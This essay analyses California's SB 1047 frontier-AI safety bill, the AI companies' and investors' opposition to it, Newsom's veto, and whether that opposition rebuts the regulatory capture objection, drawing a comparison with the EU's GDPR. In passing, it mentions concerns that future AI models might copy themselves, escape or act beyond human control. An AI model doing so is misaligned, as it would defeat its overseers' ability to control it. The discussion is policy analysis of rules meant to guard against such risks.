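# AI Companies' Opposition to California's SB 1047 as Evidence Against the Regulatory Capture Objection

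## What SB 1047 required, and why critics called it a gift to large companies

California's Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to plan for, test for and guard against catastrophes. State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. The bill grew out of a worry, which AI companies had themselves acknowledged, that future systems might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction or slip out of human control.

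The capture objection, a common reply to warnings of AI catastrophe, is that large AI companies spread them to profit from rules that shut out competitors. SB 1047 offered a test of this objection because OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and others argued that companies angling for regulation would be unlikely to fight it when it came. The strength of that argument depends on what "capture" means and on how the bill would have affected small and large firms.

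### Four meanings of capture

Regulatory capture is regulation that serves the firms it governs at the public's expense. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Nearly everyone who writes about capture cites him, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture".

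Stigler started from the state's power to coerce, which no firm has. An industry can seek to use that power to get subsidies, control the entry of rivals, hold back substitute products (as butter producers would like to do with margarine) or fix prices. A cash subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it, while a barrier to entry keeps the gains with existing firms. Stigler therefore proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

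People now use the word for at least four different things:

- Capture by design: firms seek a rule because they expect to profit from it. In the early 1930s, when railroads were using state regulation against trucks, Texas and Louisiana capped payloads at 7,000 pounds for trucks serving two or more railroad stations, and at 14,000 for trucks serving only one, which did not compete with the railroad.
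- Capture by effect: a rule entrenches large firms, whether or not they wanted it. The economist Sam Peltzman's examples, in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), include the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, whose costs led many smaller banks to exit.
- Capture after enactment: a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees once the law is in force. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, created in 1938, had not let a single new trunk airline start by the time Stigler wrote.
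- Capture by weakening: firms use their influence to block or dilute a rule, as when a company lobbies a legislature into dropping a bill's penalties. Current and former AI company employees warned in June 2024 that their firms had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

Whether a rule counts as capture by design depends entirely on the firm's motives, which are irrelevant to capture by effect. Those motives are also hard to infer from the rule itself. Stigler found that states with longer rail hauls allowed heavier trucks, and took this as a sign of railroad influence, since trucks competed less with trains over long distances. Carrigan and Coglianese relay another explanation, that those states may have been less densely populated, so heavy trucks endangered fewer people. A rule can also help an industry and the public at once, and Carrigan and Coglianese add that Stigler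 assumed a conflict between private and public interests without establishing one.

### Why Altman's testimony made people suspicious

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would write. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman proposed a new agency that would grant and revoke licences for "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape, and independent audits. The licence was the centrepiece, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, and the subcommittee's chairman afterwards praised Altman as "night and day compared to other CEOs".

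This looks bad to anyone who has read Stigler, because a licence directly controls who can enter a market, and OpenAI would have been in the market before the agency opened. Senator Lindsey Graham asked Altman why he was so willing to have an agency, and Altman replied that the technology had serious downsides as well as benefits. The AI researcher Gary Marcus told the same hearing that the big companies' preferred plan boiled down to "trust us", and that the sums at stake were mind-boggling. The industry was divided, though, and IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency.

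Altman also asked the senators to spare small companies, open-source models and researchers, and suggested a threshold based on computing power or, better, on specific dangerous capabilities. That fits poorly with a crude plot to crush startups, but it does not settle the matter, since a licence required only above a threshold would start to apply to a challenger just as it grew big enough to threaten OpenAI. Two years later Altman asked the Senate for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", in testimony that Fortune (2025) called "worlds away" from his first appearance.

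### What the final bill required

SB 1047 set a computing threshold and required tests and audits, but it did not require a licence. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to two kinds of "covered models". The first was a model trained from scratch with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, at a computing cost above $100 million. The second was an existing covered model that had been fine-tuned, meaning its parameters were adjusted by training on additional data, with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the operation counts every year, but it could not have changed the dollar figures, which rose only with inflation.

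Before training began, the developer had to have cybersecurity protections, the ability to shut down every copy of the model under its own control, and a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out the precautions, the tests for dangerous capabilities and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the state's Attorney General the full version on request. Before release, it had to assess the model, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" remained.

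SB 1047 defined critical harm to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime, and any other harm of comparable gravity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

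Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. The bill gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's parameters. It barred them from stopping or punishing employees or contractors who took concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. It also required operators of very large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

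The Attorney General would have enforced the bill by suing for damages or a court order. Fines of up to 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, or 30 per cent for repeat violations, would have applied only if a violation had caused actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the regulations on thresholds and audits. The board would have included one member from the AI industry and one from the open-source community, and no member could hold a financial interest in a company the board regulated. That ban guarded against capture after enactment, but it did not address members who hoped for a job in the industry later.

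A laboratory that spent $200 million on computing power to train a new model, using more than 10^26 operations, would be subject to every duty above. If it committed a violation that caused harm, it could be fined up to $20 million the first time and $60 million after that, on top of damages. A startup that spent $2 million fine-tuning an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, would fall below the $10 million fine-tuning threshold. It would not be a "developer" under the bill, so it would not have to write a protocol, hire an auditor or report anything.

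If the model the startup downloaded was itself covered, the original developer was responsible for the startup's version, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Guide to SB 1047*. The drafters probably intended that, but read literally, the definition of a "covered model derivative" includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which excludes the startup's $2 million version. The startup had no obligations under either reading. The bill could still affect it indirectly, because the original developer had to consider in its protocol what other people might do to its model after release. A laboratory that found this too risky might keep its next model closed, and the startup would then be unable to download it.

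### The charge that the bill favoured large companies

On 12 June 2024, while the bill was before the State Assembly, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, published *California's Gift to Big Tech*. The paper argues that the bill's definitions reach beyond the largest companies it claims to target, that its reporting duties weigh most on developers with few resources, and that a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, could demand compliance from companies of any size. It concludes that small firms could not compete under these rules. It also argues that regulation would close off open-source models, a shared resource that lets small teams compete with big ones, and so leave the market to established companies.

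The version to hold this against is the California Legislature's text of 5 June 2024, a week older than the article. (Further amendments in August, many of them along lines that the AI company Anthropic had suggested, changed the bill again.)

On the definitions, Heritage had a point that had just expired. Earlier drafts covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Training gets cheaper, so within a few years that test could have caught quite modest companies. The June text struck it out and put the $100 million floor in its place. Heritage acknowledged the change and called it insufficient. (It also described 10^26 as a number of operations per second. The figure is a total for the whole training run.)

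The complaint about developers with "meager resources" fails because the reporting duties fell on companies that spent more than $100 million on computing for a single model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, described such models as "not yet known to exist" and denied that the bill would create exorbitant costs for startups wanting to train large ones. A narrower complaint is sound, because a startup with plenty of investors' money and hardly any revenue might well train a $100 million model, and lawyers, testers and paperwork would use up a larger share of its money than of Google's. When the same committee amended a later AI bill, it added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid over-burdening smaller startups.

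Heritage was partly right about the Frontier Model Division. The Division could not fine anyone, since only the Attorney General could go to court. But the June text required developers to "implement all covered guidance", and the Division would have written some of that guidance, so its advice nearly had the force of law. However, its authority was limited to covered models, so Heritage's phrase "regardless of their size" was wrong.

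Heritage missed what may be the best argument for its side. "Covered guidance" also included industry best practices, among them the precautions that developers of comparable models were already taking. Newcomers would therefore have been legally obliged to follow the leading laboratories' practices, and any expensive ones would have been a barrier to entry, whether or not anyone intended that. The final bill softened this by requiring developers only to "consider" best practices, though a court judging reasonable care could still have compared a company's protocol with those of its peers.

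Other parts of the June text favored smaller competitors, and Heritage did not address them. A company could claim an exemption from most of the duties if its model was no more capable than one already exempt, which would help companies trying to catch up. The text also required sellers of access to covered models and large computing clusters to publish uniform prices, and it provided for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, subject to funding. The final bill dropped both the exemption and the pricing rule.

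The charge is strongest for open-weight models. Before releasing a covered model, the developer had to put in place reasonable safeguards against anyone using it, or a modified version of it, to cause critical harm. This duty was harder to meet for open releases than for closed ones, because a company can monitor users and cut them off only while the model stays on its own servers. The shutdown duty was less of a threat than many feared, because it did not cover copies on other people's machines. If developers had responded to the bill by withholding their best models, small firms would have lost out even though the bill did not cover them. Some large firms would have lost too, including Meta, whose Llama was Heritage's own example of a successful open challenger.

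All of this concerns capture by effect. Heritage offered much less evidence of capture by design. It saw "the hidden hand of Big Tech" behind many of the AI bills then before state legislatures, but named no company that had pushed for this one. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* recorded "a host of tech companies" among the supporters and a coalition of industry associations among the opponents.

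### A trade group repeats the charge

Chamber of Progress, which calls itself a center-left tech industry coalition, opposed the bill. Its campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, quoted a group called Freedom with AI, which described the bill as "a play for regulatory capture by the big corps". Chamber of Progress itself argued that the bill gave the largest companies an unfair advantage because it was harder on original models, which the coalition associated with startups, than on the derivative ones "favored by large companies".

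This claim gets the bill nearly backwards. Among original models, the bill attached duties only to those costing over $100 million, and a startup that builds on somebody else's model is making a derivative. Chamber of Progress (2024) made its argument more generally in a letter to the US Justice Department that July, warning that overly stringent AI rules create "high barriers".

Several of the largest technology companies were paying for this advocacy. A Hollywood Reporter article of 6 June 2024, excerpted on a copyright blog by Currier (2024), named Amazon, Apple and Meta among the group's members. Another article excerpted there listed Google as a past or current backer. According to the group's profile in the National Law Review, *Chamber of Progress*, corporate partners have neither a vote nor a veto over its positions, so those positions are poor evidence of what Meta or Amazon privately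 thought of SB 1047. But if any of these companies expected the bill to keep rivals out, it was also helping to fund a campaign to defeat it.

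## What the opponents said, and the governor's veto

By 18 June 2024, when the bill came before its first Assembly committee, nineteen organizations had registered as opponents, and none of them was an AI laboratory. Most were trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Flasher Barricade Association, according to the list kept by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The AI companies argued against the bill in letters instead, and their arguments differed a good deal.

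### OpenAI's letter

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, on 21 August, ten days before the legislative session ended. Kwon agreed that companies should develop and release frontier models safely, but argued that the federal government should be responsible for ensuring this. He wrote that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security and that federal agencies have the expertise to handle them. He argued that if states competed for the few experts on these risks, every agency would have fewer of them. He also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

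Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision of the bill, which is almost true. Kwon did mention the safety and security protocols, enforcement by the Attorney General, and the Board of Frontier Models, but he objected only that a state would be running them. He did not say that the protocols were too expensive, the $100 million threshold too low, or the fines too high. He also did not connect his warning that engineers would leave to any specific requirement the bill would have placed on OpenAI.

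Wiener called the threat of companies leaving a "tired argument". As Fortune (2024) reported, he pointed out that the bill would apply to any company serving Californians, wherever it was headquartered. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, he also told startup founders that the technology industry had predicted an exodus over California's 2018 privacy law, and that it never happened.

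The case for federal rules is reasonable, since one national law is easier to follow than fifty state laws, and the federal government knows far more about bioweapons than California's Attorney General does. But Congress was not close to passing a binding law. Kwon listed three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported: one backed the new US AI Safety Institute, one gave more researchers access to computing resources, and one was about AI education. As he described them, none would have required developers to do anything before releasing a model. He suggested that states work on deepfakes and hiring bias, and help build data centres and power plants. He did not mention the federal licence that Altman had proposed to the Senate fifteen months earlier.

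### Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon

Meta had made more specific complaints in June. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a five-page letter to Wiener from Rob Sherman, a vice president and deputy chief privacy officer. Sherman objected that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", because there were no agreed benchmarks for the safety tests it required.

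He was right about the benchmarks. Wiener answered, in KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, that the bill only required the laboratories to do the testing they had "repeatedly and publicly committed to perform". That is a good reply to a company that says testing is impossible, though a weaker one to a company that is willing to test but does not want a court to decide afterwards whether it chose the right tests.

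Sherman's other main objection was to the bill's obligations on open-source providers, which he called "unrealistic". Meta argued that developers would stop releasing open-weight models if they feared being held responsible for everything other people did with them. Meta had a stake in this, since people had downloaded its Llama models more than 300 million times. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that the many startups that cannot afford to train their own models had a stake too. Wiener replied to Meta that the bill "doesn't ban open sourcing", which was true but did not answer the worry that the bill would discourage open sourcing.

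Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the software company Databricks, told The Markup that if the bill passed, foreign open-weight models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. Although the bill failed, the best open-weight models were Chinese by late 2026.

Google also warned lawmakers in a letter that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup. The Markup noted that Google, Meta and Microsoft had said little in their letters about the bill's protections for whistleblowers. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, thought the real worry was legal liability, which he called "alien to tech".

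Microsoft raised concerns but did not formally oppose the bill. It told KQED that it had taken no position, would prefer federal legislation and would keep working with Wiener. Amazon's position is less clear. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog mentioned Amazon alongside Google as a source of pushback in *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*, but Amazon was not a registered opponent in June and seems never to have published a letter against the bill. It did belong to Chamber of Progress, which opposed the bill. The claim that "Big Tech opposed SB 1047" is therefore accurate for Google and Meta but overstated for Microsoft and Amazon.

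The trade associations were the least willing to compromise. On 23 August, after Wiener had accepted a round of amendments, the California Chamber of Commerce told Assembly members in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. In September a group of associations asked Newsom for a veto in a letter posted by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024). They said they would support "something similar" the following year, perhaps based on federal safety standards.

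At least one of the opponents' complaints made the bill stricter. The bill had exempted less dangerous models, but in June the Chamber pointed out that a developer had to decide whether a model qualified before training it, when there was nothing yet to test. The committee agreed that this was confusing and removed the exemption, so the full set of duties would now apply to every covered model.

### Andreessen Horowitz's letter

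The longest attack came from Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm often called a16z, which had more than $35 billion in committed capital and stakes in nearly 100 AI companies. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote to Wiener on 2 August, before the last amendments, so some of what he attacked was not in the final bill.

Ramaswamy began with the thresholds, calling the $100 million floor "largely meaningless" because, he said, even early-stage startups routinely had training costs above it. His evidence was that many had raised more than $100 million from investors, but raising that much is not the same as spending it on computing power for a single model. He also counted at least three existing models above the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, including Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1. But that threshold applied to fine-tuning, and developers had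 trained those three models from scratch.

Ramaswamy also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. But under both the committee's amendments and the final bill, a startup making small changes was not a "developer". He did find a real gap in that fine-tuning had no dollar threshold at that point, so the bill might eventually have reached small companies as computing power got cheaper. The final version added a $10 million floor.

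Ramaswamy's argument about perjury was better. The bill then required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, what critical harms a model might cause and how far their precautions might fall short. Ramaswamy accepted that perjury has to be willful, but he objected that these were guesses about the future, and that an executive who left out some remote scenario might fear prosecution. He expected lawyers to advise listing every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates useless. More than 130 founders had signed a letter from the startup incubator Y Combinator that made a cruder version of this complaint, warning that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse", which Wiener disputed. The August amendments removed the criminal penalty.

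Ramaswamy read the bill as requiring a "kill switch" for every covered model, including copies outside the developer's control, and warned that hackers could exploit it. The bill's clumsy wording invited this reading. But even an unmodified copy counted as a "derivative", and the shutdown duty covered only derivatives the developer controlled. The committee had also explained that a developer could build the shutdown capability into its hardware without changing the model.

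Ramaswamy's section on open-weight models is surprisingly weak, given how many startups depend on them. He focused on an advisory committee that would have issued guidelines for open-source developers, which he argued courts might treat as binding in practice. The testing guidelines were for models that could not cause critical harm, so it is hard to imagine a lawsuit over them. Meta made a much stronger argument, that legal responsibility for other people's misuse would deter releases.

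Two remarks in the letter bear on the capture objection. On the first page, Ramaswamy wrote that the bill had met "open pushback and widespread concerns from nearly every major developer and investor" in AI. On the seventh page, he wrote that large companies have "armies of lawyers" to deal with certification while startups must pay for outside counsel, so the bill would handicap entrepreneurs and open-source projects "to the benefit of big tech".

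Both statements could be true, because a rule can cost every company money and still hurt the small ones most. But Ramaswamy did not claim that any large company had asked for the bill. He was alleging capture by effect, and his own description of the opposition counts against capture by design. He also had a financial interest in the outcome, since his firm had stakes in nearly 100 AI companies and profited when starting one was cheap.

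### Lobbyists, members of Congress and the votes

Ghaffary (2024) reported that OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had registered lobbyists working on the bill. What the lobbyists said in private, and to whom, is unknown.

The opponents also had allies in Congress, mostly Democrats from Wiener's own state. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, sent Wiener her objections in a letter on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats 2024). Two weeks later Kwon quoted her in OpenAI's letter. On 15 August Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed in its current form. The others were Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" in her own statement.

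After the bill's next round of amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly. They welcomed the changes and supported the whistleblower protections, but argued that the science of testing AI was too immature to support such a law. They also feared that the bill would entrench the large AI companies. Supporters often said that only a few major firms would have to comply, but Lofgren and Eshoo considered this a danger because those firms could then "influence regulatory processes to protect their power". Their warning about regulatory capture after the bill became law is more careful than most of the critics' arguments, but it would apply to almost any law aimed at a few big companies, including a federal one.

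The bill passed anyway. The Assembly approved it on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, according to the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). Some press reports gave the vote as 41–9 and others as 45–11, while a release from Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, gave 49–15. The Senate then approved the amended bill 29–9, according to a second release, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. It had passed an earlier version 32–1 in May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*. The bill had lost support over the summer even as Wiener made concessions.

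### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024) opened his veto message of 29 September by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He then gave three main reasons for refusing to sign.

Newsom's first reason was that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He thought this might give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models could prove just as dangerous. This concern has some merit, since a modest model trained on biological data might be more useful to a terrorist than a huge chatbot, and the state agency could not have lowered the $100 million floor to cover it. But the obvious remedy is to regulate more developers, including small ones, which Andreessen Horowitz certainly did not want.

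Newsom's second reason was that the bill applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions", regardless of whether a system would operate in a high-risk setting, make critical decisions or handle sensitive data. This objection does not fit SB 1047 well, because a model capable of helping someone build a weapon has that capability even if its developer sells it for writing emails. It would be a good objection to a law about medical advice or hiring.

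He also wanted a law that was based on evidence and could keep up with the technology. He wrote that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not explain what analysis would have been enough or address the bill's provision for updating its computing thresholds every year.

Newsom also disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and with those who thought California had no role in regulating national security risks from AI. "A California-only approach may well be warranted", he wrote, especially if Congress did not act. He thereby rejected the central argument in OpenAI's letter. He did not mention startups, open-weight models or the bill favouring large companies, so regulatory capture was not among his stated reasons for the veto.

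### A judgment on the merits, or capture by weakening?

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and said he would have welcomed this input while there was still time to make changes. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, gave the capture-by-weakening reading, blaming the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry".

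There is decent circumstantial evidence for her view. The companies and their investors lobbied, warned that businesses would leave, and got the result they asked for. Newsom objected that the bill ignored how people use AI. The Chamber of Commerce had been making a similar complaint since June, that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk applications. Newsom's reasons were also arguments for a different bill, perhaps a broader one, but he proposed no amendments before the vote.

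None of this shows that the lobbying changed Newsom's mind. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who also runs an investment fund, had publicly made the same argument about applications, so Newsom could have picked it up without meeting a lobbyist. He had also warned against overregulation at an AI event in May, before most of the companies sent their letters. His silence over the summer is weak evidence of their influence, because governors often avoid negotiating over bills in public. When the bill passed, his spokesperson said only that he would evaluate it when it reached his desk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). It is also strange that he made a point of defending California's right to regulate if he was simply doing what OpenAI wanted.

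A less conspiratorial kind of influence seems more likely. California is home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies, and its governor would know that they matter to the state's economy even without being lobbied. He may have sincerely judged the bill on its merits and still given great weight to the risk of driving them away. Whether that counts as capture depends partly on whether the bill was good, since stopping a bad law does not harm the public.

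Newsom's later conduct does not settle the matter either. After the veto he convened a group of AI experts, and in 2025 the legislature passed SB 53, another bill by Senator Scott Wiener, based on their recommendations. According to *What They Are Saying*, from Wiener's office, SB 53 requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Newsom signed it, so he had evidently meant it when he said that California should act. But SB 53 left out the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and the compulsory outside audits, so the companies still escaped two of the most demanding parts of SB 1047.

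## Whether a company's opposition shows that a law would not help it

Critics called SB 1047 a gift to large AI companies, and several of those companies fought it. Zvi Mowshowitz thought the critics should have found this embarrassing. His argument, which he made in two blog posts in August 2024, has four steps, though he left the third unstated:

1. The bill's duties fall on companies that build very expensive models. Mowshowitz's guide to the bill concludes that it "literally applies to Big Tech and not to Little Tech".
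2. Big Tech opposes the bill. He lists Amazon, OpenAI, Google and Meta, though Amazon's place on the list is doubtful.
3. A company that expected a law to protect it from competitors would not usually fight that law.
4. So the bill would probably not protect large companies from competitors, and people who said it would should think again.

After OpenAI's letter, he used the last step to challenge critics, asking whether they would now take back the claim that the bill would give OpenAI and the rest of Big Tech a permanent monopoly. Another supporter went further after the veto, writing that the companies had proved the capture charge "exactly wrong". The third step doesn't support a claim that strong, because "not usually" allows exceptions.

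Mowshowitz accepted that the bill could favour large firms in one indirect way, described earlier. A big company, probably Meta, might hold back an open-weight model that it could not release without negligence, and startups would then be unable to use it. He was content with that result because he thought that a business plan that depends on negligence needs replacing, and that Meta would already be liable under existing law.

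Mowshowitz's answer addresses whether the outcome would be bad, but not who would profit from it. The companies that would most obviously profit are those that sell access to closed models, since they would no longer have to compete with a free one. OpenAI therefore had a reason to support the bill but opposed it, so the exception helps Mowshowitz's argument more than he claimed.

In *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* (2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely suggested a reason for the companies' opposition: licensing might help established firms, but "no firm wants to be exposed to more liability". A licence keeps newcomers out and costs its holder little afterwards. Liability is most burdensome for companies with many users and a lot of money to lose. SB 1047 relied on lawsuits and had no licensing requirement, so it offered incumbents little of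 what Stigler thought industries want from the state. Lovely's "no firm" is a bit sweeping, because a rich company can survive a judgment that would bankrupt a startup. But a startup that could never pay $500 million has less to fear from a claim of that size than Google does.

### Whose opposition counts

A company's opposition to a law is informative only if the capture theory would have led us to expect its support. Andreessen Horowitz's opposition is not informative, because the firm makes its money by funding challengers. It would oppose a law that entrenched incumbents, but it would also oppose one that just cost its companies money.

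Meta is a mixed case because it could easily have afforded auditors, but it gave away open-weight models, the kind of release the bill made riskiest. A proponent of the capture objection could argue that closed laboratories wanted the bill in order to hurt Meta. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just finished two years at OpenAI, defended the bill in a blog post, *In Support of SB 1047* (2024). A commenter there similarly found it plausible that the bill's main purpose was to discourage releases like Llama.

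OpenAI's and Google's opposition is the most informative because both companies train frontier models, keep their best ones closed and could easily have paid for compliance. If the bill was going to shut out competitors, they were the companies that would have benefited. Microsoft and Amazon mostly kept quiet, which is little evidence either way.

Elon Musk's company xAI had started late and was trying to catch up with OpenAI, yet Musk said that California should probably pass the bill, which was supposed to protect leading companies and which two of them opposed. His support is limited evidence, though, because he had called for AI regulation for many years and may not have been thinking of xAI's interests.

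### A law can help a company and still cost it more

Suppose a law costs a company *c* in compliance, legal risk and delay, and earns it *g* by hampering its rivals. A company that understands its own interests will oppose the law if *c* is greater than *g*. Its opposition therefore shows that *g* is less than *c*, but *g* could still be greater than zero.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a law costs a company $50 million (*c*) and that the company gains $20 million from its rivals' difficulties (*g*). The company ends up $30 million worse off, so it lobbies against the law. But its rivals may be in worse shape than it is, so the law may entrench the company even though nobody designed it to help that company. In the terms used earlier, this would be capture by effect without capture by design.

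There are reasons to think *g* was above zero. In his May 2024 article *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, Mowshowitz conceded that regulation can protect incumbents and that this bill might do so "to a non-trivial degree" among companies training frontier models. Seth Finkelstein, a programmer who argued with Aaronson in the comments, thought a small company might spend a fortune on lawyers and expert witnesses just to prove that it fell below the $100 million threshold. Aaronson replied that the big money was on the other side, which does not answer the point about legal costs.

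The bill itself provides a better answer. The developer makes its own reasonable assessment of the cost, using average market prices for cloud computing, and the Attorney General brings any lawsuit, so a rival could not use the threshold to sue. A startup that spends $5 million can do the calculation easily, though one that spends $95 million might well need lawyers.

How much the opposition shows about *g* also depends on the size of *c*. Mowshowitz expected compliance to be cheap. His guide cites a thinly traded prediction market that gave an 81 per cent chance of an audit being available for less than $500,000, which is half a per cent of a $100 million training run. If compliance was that cheap and the companies still opposed the bill, they must have expected to gain even less from it. But if compliance would have been ruinous, as some critics insisted, the companies could have expected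 a large gain and still opposed the bill.

This reasoning fails if *c* includes more than the cost of compliance. Aaronson could make sense of the tech leaders' opposition only by supposing that they saw the bill as a stalking horse for much harsher laws, which would follow once lawmakers accepted that people worried about AI catastrophe deserved a hearing. On this view, the bill's own contents hardly mattered. A company that expected those later laws would include their cost in *c*, which could then run to billions of dollars, and its opposition would tell us almost nothing about *g*.

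### The European privacy law as a test case

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, shows that *g* can be real for a company that lobbied against the law. The European Commission proposed it in January 2012, and it came into force in May 2018, according to Christou and Rashid's *Interest Group Lobbying in the European Union*.

Facebook's efforts are unusually well documented, because an internal memo leaked. Computer Weekly's *Facebook asked George Osborne to influence EU data protection law* describes how its executives lobbied at the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2013. They told Ireland's prime minister that the draft law threatened jobs, innovation and economic growth. They also assured Viviane Reding, the commissioner behind the law, that they supported it, but according to the memo "she couldn't really hear". A year later Sheryl Sandberg,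 the chief operating officer, warned the Irish prime minister that new data protection or tax laws might make Facebook consider "different options" for investing in Europe, a warning much like those Californian legislators heard in 2024.

The Register (2014) reported that Google wanted an amendment to remove people's right to have search engines delete irrelevant information about them. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (2013) said that both companies lobbied against the draft, and described dozens of amendments that members of the European Parliament had copied word for word from industry papers. The lobbying had limited success, since the maximum fine rose from 2 per cent of a company's annual sales in the draft to 4 per cent in the final law.

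Two groups of economists then measured how the market for web technology changed. This technology consists of outside services that websites use for purposes such as advertising and analytics. In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the law took effect to six months after. Websites cut back on outside services, and every provider lost business. Google lost proportionately less than the others, so its market share rose, notably in advertising and analytics.

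Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied more than 27,000 top websites. In the week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, the websites' use of outside technology providers fell by 15 per cent for EU residents. The websites tended to keep the biggest providers, and concentration among providers rose by 17 per cent, mainly because Google's and Facebook's relative shares grew. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

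A rising share of a shrinking market is just what the cost and gain model allows. Imagine that Google handles 50 requests out of every 100, and that after the law it handles 45 out of 80. Its share has gone up from 50 to 56 per cent, and it has still lost a tenth of its business. It would have been right to lobby against the law, and a small competitor would have been right to complain that the law favoured Google. (These numbers are invented, and requests from websites are only a rough guide to profits.)

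This result does not carry over directly to SB 1047. The GDPR applied to small companies as well as large ones. It could also make a website jointly responsible for violations by the services it used, which probably made a big, familiar provider look like the safe choice. SB 1047 exempted nearly all small developers and put no such responsibility on their customers. The European case shows that a law can favour a company that opposes it, but I expect any similar gain from SB 1047 would have been smaller.

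### Opposing one law while wanting another

OpenAI might have fought SB 1047 because it hoped for a different law that would protect it better. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, and the company's 2024 letter asked for federal rules. *The Controversial SB-1047 AI Bill Has Silicon Valley on High Alert* (2024), a newsletter article, argues that the big laboratories had urged national regulation and then treated a state bill as worse than nothing. It suggests that this seems to vindicate those who accused them of trying to use regulation to keep newer competitors from succeeding as they had.

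In August 2024 OpenAI supported another California bill, AB 3211, which would have required companies to label AI-generated content. Mowshowitz suggested that OpenAI might have wanted to head off other bills, expected an advantage over competitors, or simply thought the bill was a good idea.

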